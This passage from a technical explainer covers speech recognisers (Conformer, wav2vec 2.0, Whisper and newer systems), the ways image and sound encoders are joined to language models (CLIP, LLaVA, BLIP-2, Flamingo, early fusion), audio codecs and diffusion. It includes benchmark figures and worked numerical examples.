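FFN is a feed-forward network. Each Conformer layer has two, one at each end, and multiplies the output of each by one half. Norm rescales the result.

LibriSpeech, the standard English test, consists of audiobook recordings divided into a "clean" part and a harder part called "other". The largest Conformer, with 119 million parameters, had word error rates of 2.1% on clean and 4.3% on other. An earlier Transformer with 139 million parameters had rates of 2.4% and 5.6%. The gain also appeared in Mandarin. *Recent Developments on ESPnet Toolkit Boosted by Conformer* (2020) reports character error rates of 4.7% for a Conformer and 6.7% for a Transformer on one set of recordings, although the Transformer was trained with less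 data augmentation.

It is less clear how much of this comes from convolution. Gulati and colleagues turned a Conformer back into a Transformer step by step, keeping the number of parameters the same. Removing the convolution raised the error rate on the harder recordings from 4.5% to 4.9%, and they call convolution the most important difference. But the last step, removing relative position encoding, raised the error rate more, from 5.0% to 5.6%. This encoding marks how far apart two frames are instead of where each one is. Each step built on the ones before, so the order may have affected the sizes of these changes.

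### Learning from speech without transcripts

The Conformer was trained on 970 hours of transcribed speech, and most of the world's nearly 7,000 languages have far less. Untranscribed recordings are much easier to collect, but BERT's method of hiding words and predicting them doesn't transfer directly, because speech has no fixed vocabulary of sounds for a model to choose from.

In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had the model learn its own vocabulary. Seven convolutional layers turn the raw measurements, rather than a spectrogram, into about 49 vectors a second, each covering 25 milliseconds. Training hides about half of these vectors before a Transformer processes the sequence. The vectors are hidden in stretches, averaging 299 milliseconds, because hiding only single vectors would make the task too easy, as with image patches.

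At each hidden position, the model has to pick out the right sound from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong ones come from other hidden positions in the same recording. Each candidate is a code, a combination of one entry from each of two learned lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations. The training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(c,\,q)/\kappa}}{\sum_{\tilde q}e^{\,\text{sim}(c,\,\tilde q)/\kappa}}$$

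where $c$ is the Transformer's output at the hidden position, $q$ is the correct code, $\tilde q$ runs over all the candidates and $\kappa$ is a constant. The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The fraction is a softmax, so the penalty shrinks as the model gives the correct code a larger share of the probability.

The codes discard detail, which improves the model's speech recognition. When Baevski and colleagues used the original vectors as candidates instead, the model chose correctly 78% of the time, up from 62%, but its word error rate after fine-tuning rose from 8.0% to 8.6%. They think that details of the voice and background noise made the correct candidate easier to identify, so the model could choose correctly without learning as much about speech in general.

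In *HuBERT* (2021), Hsu, Bolte and colleagues created the training labels in a separate step, by sorting slices of sound into clusters and numbering the clusters. They then trained the model to predict the labels of hidden slices. According to *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (2022), HuBERT alternates between clustering and prediction, and its results match or improve on those of wav2vec 2.0. The clusters needn't correspond to real speech sounds. Hsu and colleagues found that the consistency of the clustering matters more than the quality of the labels.

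Baevski and colleagues pretrained wav2vec 2.0 on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, then fine-tuned it with CTC on different amounts of transcribed speech, the smallest being ten minutes (48 short recordings). The table gives the word error rates on LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" sets, in that order.

| Transcribed speech | No language model | Simple language model | Transformer language model |
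|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40.2 / 38.7 | 6.6 / 10.3 | 4.8 / 8.2 |
| 1 hour | 17.2 / 20.3 | 3.8 / 7.1 | 2.9 / 5.8 |
| 10 hours | 6.3 / 10.0 | 3.0 / 5.8 | 2.6 / 4.9 |
| 960 hours | 2.2 / 4.5 | 2.0 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 3.3 |

The best-known result is a 4.8% word error rate from ten minutes of transcribed speech. Tabrej and colleagues call it state of the art, although the Conformer had already reached 1.9% using all of LibriSpeech's transcripts. The 4.8% result depended on a language model trained on a large amount of text. Without one, the recogniser got about 40% of words wrong, so a language with ten minutes of transcripts and little written text would not get the same benefit.

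Masked prediction is still in use. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba pretrains the encoder of its latest recogniser to predict hidden sounds, and a fixed random calculation produces the correct answers for training. Many of the encoder's layers start with parameters from Qwen3, a language model. This puts the idea behind the experiment with frozen GPT-2 layers to practical use.

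### Whisper's 680,000 hours

An encoder pretrained on sound alone can't write a transcript until someone fine-tunes it, and fine-tuning on one dataset can make it rely on that dataset's quirks. Radford and colleagues instead trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet that came with transcripts. This is weak supervision, because nobody had checked that the transcripts were right. About 117,000 of those hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations.

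Many of the transcripts were the output of older speech recognisers, and Radford and colleagues tried to remove these. Text entirely in capitals or without commas was a common sign of machine output. They also compared the language of each recording with that of its transcript, but this didn't always work. The data contained 9,000 hours of supposed translation from Welsh, most of which was English speech with English captions.

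A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, with no language model, and the largest Whisper both had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. Across 13 other test sets, including phone calls and meetings, the average error rate was 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0 and 12.8% for Whisper. Whisper had trained on more varied recordings and also had a decoder that models language. The comparison can't show how much each contributed, and Radford and colleagues leave the question open.

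More data helped some languages much more than others. Training on the full set instead of about 54,000 hours lowered the average English error rate by only one point, to 9.9%, but lowered the multilingual average from 36.4% to 29.2%. Across languages, the error rate roughly halved for every 16-fold increase in training data.

### How Whisper writes a transcript

Whisper has the same encoder-decoder design as the 2017 translation model. Its largest version has 1.55 billion parameters, with 32 layers each in the encoder and decoder.

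The decoder's sequence begins with control tokens, which let one model do several jobs. They come in this order:

1. A start marker.
2. A token for one of 99 languages, or a token for "no speech".
3. A token for the task, either transcription or translation into English.
4. A token that turns timestamps off, if the user doesn't want them.
5. The text, with start and end times to the nearest 20 milliseconds if timestamps are on.
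6. An end marker.

For a German recording, the decoder produces English text after the tokens for German and translation, and German text after the tokens for German and transcription. During training, the decoder learns to predict the control tokens as well as the words, so it can identify the language. Users can also set the language by supplying its token.

Text from earlier in the recording can come before the start marker. Radford and colleagues included this text in some training examples so that the decoder could use it to resolve unclear sounds. If a speaker has already mentioned hydralazine, for instance, the decoder gives that name a higher probability when a similar sound occurs later.

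### When the sound is unclear

Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". It predicts the next token as a text model does, but with the recording as additional evidence:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}P(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,H,\,c)$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $H$ is the encoder's output, $c$ is the control tokens and any earlier text, and $y_{<t}$ is the transcript so far. $H$ can be enough to identify the next word when the sound is clear. But if a cough covers the word, several words may fit the sound about equally well, and the model can use the surrounding text to choose between them.

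The effect is easiest to calculate for a recogniser with a separate language model. Tabrej and colleagues describe a common method, which adds the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, with an adjustable weight on the language model's. With a weight of 1, this is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose someone dictates "add a cup of flour" while a kettle whistles. From the sound alone, the recogniser gives "cut" a probability of 0.5 and "cup" 0.4. The language model gives "cut" 0.001 and "cup" 0.3. The products are 0.0005 for "cut" and 0.12 for "cup", so the system chooses "cup".

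Now suppose the speaker asks for a tablespoon of baking powder. Based on the sound, "tablespoon" scores 0.6 and "teaspoon" 0.3. The language model, trained on ordinary recipes, scores them 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 for "tablespoon" and 0.15 for "teaspoon", so the system transcribes the wrong word, even though the right one scored twice as high on sound. In Whisper, one network learns from sound and text together, so engineers have no separate language-model weight to reduce.

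Early versions of Whisper often wrote plausible but wrong names for the people speaking. Many transcripts on the internet name the speaker, but 30 seconds of sound rarely reveals who it is. Radford and colleagues removed this behavior by briefly fine-tuning the model on transcripts without speaker names. Whisper can also produce whole sentences that nobody said.

### Longer recordings

Whisper accepts only 30 seconds of audio at a time, so it transcribes longer recordings in segments. The timestamps it predicts in one segment determine where the next one starts. A mistake in one segment can therefore cause errors in the next.

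Radford and colleagues added several safeguards. One compresses the output with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high compression ratio suggests that the decoder is stuck in a loop. Whisper then tries again with more randomness in its choice of words. Another safeguard treats a stretch of audio as silent only if the "no speech" token is likely and the transcript has a low probability, because the token alone wasn't reliable enough.

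Together, the safeguards lowered the average word error rate on seven sets of long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%. Supplying the preceding text helped on most of these sets, but it raised the rate from 4.6% to 6.2% on clips from a late-night comedy show.

### Recognisers in 2025 and 2026

Many newer recognisers replace the decoder with a complete language model already trained on text. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that joins a speech encoder to a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The encoder produces 12.5 tokens a second, so 30 seconds of audio becomes 375 tokens, a quarter of Whisper's 1,500.

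*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares speech recognisers under the same conditions. Its March 2026 results cover 86 systems, including those in the table below. The first three columns of numbers are average word error rates, and speed is the number of seconds of audio transcribed per second on one graphics processor.

| Recogniser | Short English clips | Five other European languages | Long English recordings | Speed | Languages |
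|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 3.83 | 9.73 | 525 | 14 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen | 5.63 | not given | 11.2 | 418 | 1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.76 | 5.11 | not given | 148 | 30, plus 22 Chinese dialects |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83 | 2.67 | 7.32 | not given | over 90 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet v3 | 6.32 | 4.81 | 10.7 | 3,330 | 25 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44 | 4.81 | 11.2 | 146 | 99 |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR | 8.14 | 4.39 | not given | 66 | 1,676 |

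The models that score best on short English clips join a Conformer-type encoder to a Transformer decoder, which in some cases is a language model. Parakeet, which uses a type of transducer, is less accurate on these clips than Canary Qwen but about eight times as fast. Omnilingual ASR builds on wav2vec 2.0 and covers by far the most languages.

Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser in English, but about a third of the open models on the leaderboard use its encoder or its design. Srivastav and colleagues attribute this to its pretraining on many languages. Whisper has kept some of its multilingual lead. On a test in 30 languages, Shi and colleagues measured a word error rate of 8.2% for Whisper and 12.6% for their own model. In heavy noise, their model got 16.2% of Mandarin characters wrong and Whisper got 63.2% wrong, but they had built that test set themselves.

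Alibaba trains its latest recogniser with reinforcement learning that rewards a low word error rate, separately rewards correct keywords, and penalises invented text. With the keyword reward, writing "hydroxyzine" for "hydralazine" can reduce the model's reward more than dropping "the" does.

Whisper also helps produce training data for its successors. Radford and colleagues tried to keep machine-written transcripts out of Whisper's training data, but Alibaba uses Whisper and two other recognisers to write transcripts for its own. Alibaba later has another recogniser transcribe the recordings again and discards any example where the two versions differ by a word error rate of more than 30%. This removes badly garbled transcripts, but if the two versions of an eight-word sentence differ only in the name of a drug, the error rate is 12.5% and the wrong name can stay in the data.

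## How are images and sound joined to a language model?

An image encoder and a language model that were trained separately have unrelated embeddings. Nothing in their training makes the vector for a patch of banana skin resemble the embedding of the word "banana", and the two vectors may differ in length. Engineers can train an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar vectors for matching images and text, train a connector between two already trained models, or train one model on both images and text from the start.

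### Matching images to captions

OpenAI's CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both from scratch on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first tried predicting the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. A much simpler model that predicted the caption's words in no particular order learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times as fast. Training the model only to match captions to images was a further four times as efficient.

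Each encoder turns its input into one vector. Learned matrices bring the image and text vectors to the same length, and the model rescales each so that its squared numbers add up to 1. Multiplying two such vectors number by number and adding the results gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. The model multiplies each similarity by a learned scale. If $S_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss (the number that training tries to lower) is

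$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{S_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{S_{ji}}}\right]$$

Both fractions are softmaxes. The first is the share that image $i$ gives to its own caption out of all the captions in the batch, and the second is the share that caption $i$ gives to its own image. Here is a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and a scale of 10:

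| Photograph | "a dog on the grass" | "bananas in a bowl" | "a red bus" | Share for the right caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Bananas | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Bus | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Share for the right photograph | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.79 | |

The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the six shares, or 0.23. If the encoders could not tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, every share would be one third and the loss would be 1.10. Training raises the numbers on the diagonal relative to the rest. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch needed over a billion similarities.

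### Classifying without task-specific training

CLIP can sort photographs into categories without training on examples of them. For ImageNet, we write "A photo of a beagle." and a similar sentence for each of the other 999 categories. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and CLIP picks the category whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Wording affects accuracy, partly because a label on its own can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one category for cranes, the birds, and another for construction cranes. Putting the label in a sentence raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5.

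CLIP did poorly at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car and detecting tumours in tissue samples. Radford and colleagues call these tasks specialised, complex or abstract. Counting is not very specialised, though, and the way CLIP learns is one possible reason for the weakness.

### What the captions leave out

The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out that CLIP's only training signal is which images and texts belong together. Training therefore rewards the encoder for recording a detail only if it helps pick out the right caption.

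Suppose the bananas in the batch above are green, but no caption mentions ripeness. The encoder could record it by adding another number, say 0.75, to the photograph's vector. The caption vectors have 0 in that place, so their dot products with the photograph's vector stay the same. But the extra number increases the vector's length from 1 to 1.25, and rescaling it to length 1 divides every similarity by 1.25. The banana row changes from 1, 4 and 3 to 0.8, 3.2 and 2.4. Recording ripeness therefore lowers the share for the right caption from 0.71 to 0.65, which makes the loss slightly worse.

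The same number would help if one caption said "green bananas" and another said "ripe bananas". But in a batch of 32,768 captions, few pairs are likely to differ in only one small detail, so training does little to make the model record such details. How many bananas there are, or which way a dog is facing, may be even less likely than colour to decide a match.

The calculation applies only to the single vector that CLIP compares with captions. Many vision-language models instead use the vectors for individual patches, from earlier in the encoder, which may still contain the colour. But CLIP's training shapes these vectors only indirectly, so nothing guarantees that they keep the colour.

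### A connector between two trained models

CLIP can rank existing sentences, but it can't write an answer. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which feeds the patch vectors from a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a language model. A single learned matrix $W$ connects the two by turning each patch vector $z$ into a vector $Wz$ with the same number of dimensions as a word embedding.

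Training has two stages, and the image encoder stays frozen throughout. The first stage trains only the matrix, using 595,000 captioned images. Liu and colleagues compare this to training an image tokenizer for the existing language model. The second stage trains both the matrix and the language model on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning. Both stages use the ordinary next-token prediction loss, computed only on the answer.

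The 158,000 answers came from a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. It received captions of each photograph and a list of objects with their coordinates, and was told to answer as though it were looking at the picture. Anything it added to this information was an inference or a guess, and LLaVA then learned to give such answers about real images.

A second paper by the same group, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the matrix with a two-layer MLP (a small feed-forward network), accepts larger images and trains on more questions with short factual answers. Replacing the matrix raised accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, only from 46.8% to 47.3%. Training takes about a day on one computer with eight graphics processors. Researchers still use the recipe to compare image encoders. For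 example, *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) changes only the encoder in LLaVA-1.5.

### One picture and one question

Suppose someone gives the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of green bananas, 1,200 pixels wide and 900 high, and asks "What colour are the bananas?" In the version that *OnceSelect* (2026) describes, the program first pads the photograph to a square, then shrinks it to 336 by 336 pixels. It cuts the result into 576 patches, 24 rows of 24, each 14 pixels square. Each patch consists of 588 numbers, and a quarter of the patches contain only padding.

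The CLIP encoder turns each image patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers that also reflects the rest of the image. The connector takes these vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer and converts each one separately into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the length of Vicuna's word embeddings. It outputs 576 vectors, one for each patch.

Next, the program inserts these vectors among the embeddings of the question. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes how a small open model for text, images and sound does this. The text sequence contains a run of placeholder tokens, and the image or sound vectors replace their embeddings. If the question is eight tokens long, the language model has a sequence of 584 tokens, not counting any standing instructions. Attention has 341,056 pairs to score, compared with 64 for the question alone.

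If the image comes before the question, the mask lets every word of the question attend to all 576 image tokens, but the image tokens cannot attend to the question. When training the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question.

The language model then writes its answer as usual, and it can use the image tokens again for each new token. After "The bananas are", the language prior favours "yellow" as the next word, while the image tokens should favour "green". No separate step checks the chosen word against the picture.

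Larger images and videos take up much more of the sequence. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports up to 2,880 tokens per image for LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA that encodes up to five views of an image separately, and 2,048 tokens for an eight-frame video in a related model. Some image tokens seem to be redundant. *Semantic Equitable Clustering* (2024) grouped similar tokens, which reduced LLaVA-1.5's image tokens from 577 (counting the class token) to 257. The model ran 1.7 times as fast, and its score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, rose from 58.2 to 59.6.

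### Thirty-two learned queries

The number of image tokens can also be fixed in advance. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) places a small Transformer, the Q-Former, between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. The Q-Former's input is 32 learned vectors, called queries, which are the same for every picture. They gather information from the image through attention, with the image features as keys and values. One of the image encoders used produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers per picture, which the Q-Former condenses into 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers.

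The Q-Former first trains without the language model, on three tasks:

- matching images with captions, much as CLIP does
- writing the caption
- judging whether an image and a text belong together

When the Q-Former writes a caption, its text tokens can get information about the image only through the 32 queries. In a second stage, a learned matrix converts the queries' output vectors to the length of word embeddings, and these vectors are placed before the text. The Q-Former and the matrix are trained so that the frozen language model produces the right words.

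Li and colleagues call the Q-Former an information bottleneck that passes on the most useful visual information and removes what is irrelevant. But the captions determine what counts as relevant, so the Q-Former's training has the same problem as CLIP's. The Q-Former also produces the same 32 vectors for a given image whatever the user asks, though a successor called InstructBLIP gives it the question too.

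### Attention layers with a gate

DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) feeds images and video to a language model through new attention layers instead of adding image tokens to the text sequence. It starts with a frozen image encoder and frozen language models of up to 70 billion parameters. A trained module similar to the Q-Former reduces each image or video to 64 tokens. The new layers, placed between the existing layers of the language model, take their queries from the text and their keys and values from those 64 tokens.

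Randomly initialised layers would disrupt a language model that already works. Each new attention stage therefore has a gate:

$$y'=y+\tanh(\alpha)\cdot\text{Attention}(y,\,v)$$

Here $y$ holds the text vectors, $v$ holds the image tokens, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that starts at 0. Since $\tanh(0)=0$, the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the new layers. If training moves $\alpha$ to 0.5, the image contribution is multiplied by $\tanh(0.5)\approx0.46$. A second gate of the same kind scales the output of the feed-forward network that follows.

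Flamingo trained on web pages with text and pictures, over two billion captioned images, and 27 million short videos. Each text token can attend directly only to the most recent image before it, and gets information about earlier images through the text. This worked better than giving tokens direct access to all the images, and it let the model use 32 images per sequence after training on at most five.

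### Which parts have to learn?

| Model | Image encoder | Connector | Language model | Tokens per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | frozen | trained | frozen in stage 1, trained in stage 2 | 576 |
| BLIP-2 | frozen | trained | frozen | 32 |
| Flamingo | frozen | trained | frozen, with new trained layers in between | 64, outside the text sequence |

On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, BLIP-2 scored 65.0, while the largest Flamingo scored 56.3 with 54 times as many trained parameters. BLIP-2 had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included captioned photographs from COCO, the collection that VQAv2's photographs come from. Flamingo's training data came only from the web.

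The evidence on connectors is mixed. Alayrac and colleagues found that Flamingo's 64-token module worked better than an MLP. *Efficient Multi-modal Large Language Models via Visual Token Grouping* (2024) reports that in LLaVA-1.5, an MLP beat a Q-Former on five of six measures and was 0.3 points behind on the sixth, with the same training data and the same listed number of image tokens. The amount of data may explain the difference, since Flamingo trained on billions of images and LLaVA-1.5 on about 1.2 million examples. An MLP has less to learn because it only translates each patch, while a Q-Former also has to learn which information to keep.

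A frozen language model can work with images better than the early systems suggested. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) at the AI hosting company Baseten trained a connector with only 50 million parameters. It joins the image encoder of the large model Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. Their system scored 71.4% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, compared with 34.0% for BLIP-2. GLM-5.2 scored 63.6% without the pictures, so most of the improvement came from the language model's knowledge.

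The same project suggests that a connector can fail to pass on information that the encoder has recorded. Lee and colleagues trained the connector further on 1,000 examples of finding the same point in two pictures. Accuracy on a separate test of this skill rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. Neither the encoder nor the language model had changed, so the encoder must already have recorded much of what the task needed. Other skills improved much less. For example, accuracy at judging which of two surfaces is lighter rose from 27.6% to 35.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

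Image vectors can change how a frozen model answers. Lee and colleagues first trained the connector on examples that gave the answer without any reasoning. GLM-5.2 then tended to skip its usual written reasoning when it received an image, although none of its parameters had changed. They restored the reasoning by using reinforcement learning on pictures of mathematics problems, again training only the connector.

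The projected image vectors initially bear little resemblance to word vectors. In GLM-5.2, the cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, so much of the convergence takes place inside the language model.

### One model from the start

All of these systems use late fusion, in which a separate encoder processes the image before it is combined with text. In early fusion, one Transformer processes both from its first layer. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), Meta trained Chameleon on text, images and code together from the beginning, and the model has no separate encoder for each modality.

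Chameleon represents images as entries in the same vocabulary it uses for text. A learned image tokenizer converts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024). The shared vocabulary has 65,536 entries. The model predicts the next token in a mixed sequence of text and image codes, so it can produce images as well as text.

Using codes throws away a lot of detail. Each code is one of 8,192 and takes 13 bits, so the picture's 1,024 codes take about 1.7 kilobytes. The original pixels take 786 kilobytes, over 470 times as much. A projected patch in LLaVA is a list of numbers that can take any value, so it is not limited to a fixed set of codes.

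Early joining doesn't require codes. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) used a single learned matrix to turn image patches into vectors, as ViT does, and fed the vectors straight into the main Transformer. Each text token could draw only on earlier tokens, while the tokens of an image could all draw on one another.

### Early against late joining

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to compare the two approaches. Most had between 300 million and 4 billion parameters. They trained both versions from scratch on the same mixture of captioned images, web documents with pictures, and plain text. Only the late version had a separate image encoder.

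With equal computation, models with early and late joining did about equally well at predicting text they had not trained on. Each doubling of computation lowered the loss by roughly 3% in both. Early joining did slightly better in smaller models, needed fewer parameters for the same result, trained faster and used less memory. On five sets of questions about images, fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% with early joining and 46.8% with late joining. The largest gap was on TextVQA, where early joining scored 28.1% and late joining 25.8%. Late joining was slightly ahead on GQA.

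These results count against the idea that a separate encoder is inherently better. They are less relevant to the choice most developers face, because developers usually start with an already trained encoder and language model. Shukor and colleagues tested part of this by comparing an early-joining model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model trained on over 2 trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and web documents. Starting from a trained language model can therefore save a lot of training.

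All the images in the study by Shukor and colleagues measured 224 by 224 pixels, too small for a page of text to be legible. A larger image produces many more tokens, and an early-joining model has no encoder to condense them first. The researchers list this as a limitation, and they did not determine whether their results hold for extremely large models.

They also tried a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several feed-forward networks and a learned router sends each token to one of them. This lowered the loss further. Although text and images shared the model from the start and the router was not set up to separate them, some experts came to handle mostly one or the other, especially in the first and last layers. Learned routing worked better than assigning one network to text and another to images.

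### Sound takes the same routes

A recording can enter a language model through a connector, as an image does. *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual audio-language model as a text model with an added audio encoder and a module that aligns the two. Sound can also enter as codes, or discrete tokens. In the *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (2025) design, the audio encoder turns the recording into these tokens, and a language model then processes them.

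The older approach is a chain in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a language model answers it and a third program reads the answer aloud. The language model receives only the transcript. If a patient says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice after a long pause, the transcript may contain only "I'm fine". It may also omit sarcasm, the stress on a word, a change of speaker or a smoke alarm in the background.

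A transcript also omits the recogniser's uncertainty. In the dictated recipe from the last section, "tablespoon" fitted the sound twice as well as "teaspoon", but the recogniser wrote "teaspoon". The text alone gives a language model no sign that another word was possible, but a model that receives the sound vectors could, in principle, use them with the rest of the conversation to choose between the two words.

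Whether it can do so in practice depends on what the audio encoder has kept. Training an encoder only to write transcripts does little to make it record a shaking voice, just as CLIP's training does little to make it record the colour of bananas when captions leave it out. A transcript also has the advantage that people can read it and, if the recipe comes out wrong, check whether the mistake was already in the text the language model received.

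### What developers use now

Most open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with published designs still use late joining. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design as an encoder, a projector and a language model. According to *Script* (2025), successive versions of InternVL have kept this design, with an MLP as the projector.

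The encoder has changed more than the connector. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, *VisionPangu* (2026) replaces CLIP with an encoder taken from InternVL3 and trained further because, according to the paper, this encoder keeps local structure and fine detail better than the CLIP encoder in the original LLaVA. Developers can also adjust the language model without retraining all of it. *OnceSelect* freezes the original parameters of LLaVA's language model and trains small additions to its matrices, a method called LoRA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million.

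Alibaba's Qwen models join sound and images to the same language model. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a system with two parts, a Thinker that processes the inputs and writes text and a Talker that produces speech. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) keeps this division. Its vision and audio encoders feed the Thinker. The audio encoder was trained on 40 million hours of recordings and produces 6.25 vectors a second, or about 188 for thirty seconds of sound, an eighth of Whisper's 1,500. Speech at 150 words a minute gets two or three vectors per word, which must represent both the word and how the speaker said it.

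OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how many tokens an image becomes inside them, which parts were trained together or how much detail is lost in the conversion. The term "natively multimodal" doesn't specify the design either. Shukor and colleagues use it for any model trained on all its modalities from the start, including those with a separate image encoder.

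## How does a Transformer produce images, speech and actions?

A decoder picks each text token from a fixed vocabulary, but pixels, sound waves and arm movements have no such vocabulary. Engineers handle this in two main ways. They can compress the data into codes from a learned list and have the Transformer predict the codes the way it predicts words. Or they can keep the data as ordinary numbers and train the Transformer to turn random noise into an image, a sound or a movement in small steps.

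### Sound as a series of codes

A neural audio codec compresses sound with one network, the encoder, and rebuilds it with another. The codec in *SoundStream* (2021) works with 24,000 measurements of the sound per second. Its encoder turns every 320 measurements into one vector, or frame, which makes 75 frames a second. The codec then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook, and stores only that entry's number. With 1,024 entries, the number takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

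One entry per frame would be a very rough match. At 6,000 bits per second, each frame can have 80 bits, but a single list that used all 80 would need 2⁸⁰ entries, about a million billion billion. SoundStream uses eight lists of 1,024 entries. The first list supplies the closest match to the vector, and each later list supplies the closest match to whatever error remains. Here is the same method, called residual quantisation, with a single number, 7.3, and three short invented lists:

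| List | Still to match | Nearest entry | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 7.3 | 5 | 5 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 2.3 | 2 | 7 |
| −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7.4 |

Nine stored entries can express 27 different combinations. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) gives the general formula for the number of bits per second:

$$R=f_r\cdot n_q\cdot\log_2|\mathcal V|$$

Here $f_r$ is the number of frames per second, $n_q$ is the number of codes per frame and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of entries in each list. In SoundStream's example, the rate is 75 × 8 × 10 = 6,000 bits per second. An uncompressed recording with 16 bits per measurement takes 384,000 bits per second, or 64 times as many.

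Listeners rated SoundStream at 3,000 bits per second above Opus, a codec used in Zoom, at 6,000 bits per second. This is partly because SoundStream is trained both to match the original recording and to produce sound that a discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator is a network that learns to tell rebuilt sound from real sound. If the codes have lost a detail, filling it in with a realistic guess can therefore score better in training than leaving it blurred.

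### Predicting the codes

*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's EnCodec, a similar codec with a small Transformer added. The Transformer predicts the codes of the next frame from the codes of earlier frames. This can shrink the compressed sound by up to another 40%, because codes that are easy to predict need fewer bits. The same kind of prediction can generate new codes, which the codec turns into sound, much as Chameleon produces pictures.

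The sequences get long, though. At 75 frames a second and eight codes per frame, thirty seconds of speech takes 18,000 codes, while its transcript might have 75 words. Speech generators therefore need codecs with fewer frames per second, or a way to predict several codes in one step.

### Removing noise step by step

Diffusion models work without a list of codes. During training, a program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

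$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases, so a large $t$ leaves almost pure noise. The model receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and any extra information $c$, such as a caption, and predicts the noise. In its simplest form, the training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many images, noise samples and values of $t$:

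$$\mathcal L=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

For example, if one number in the image is 0.8, $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ and the noise is −0.5, the mixture is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If the model predicts noise of −0.4, the loss is 0.1², or 0.01.

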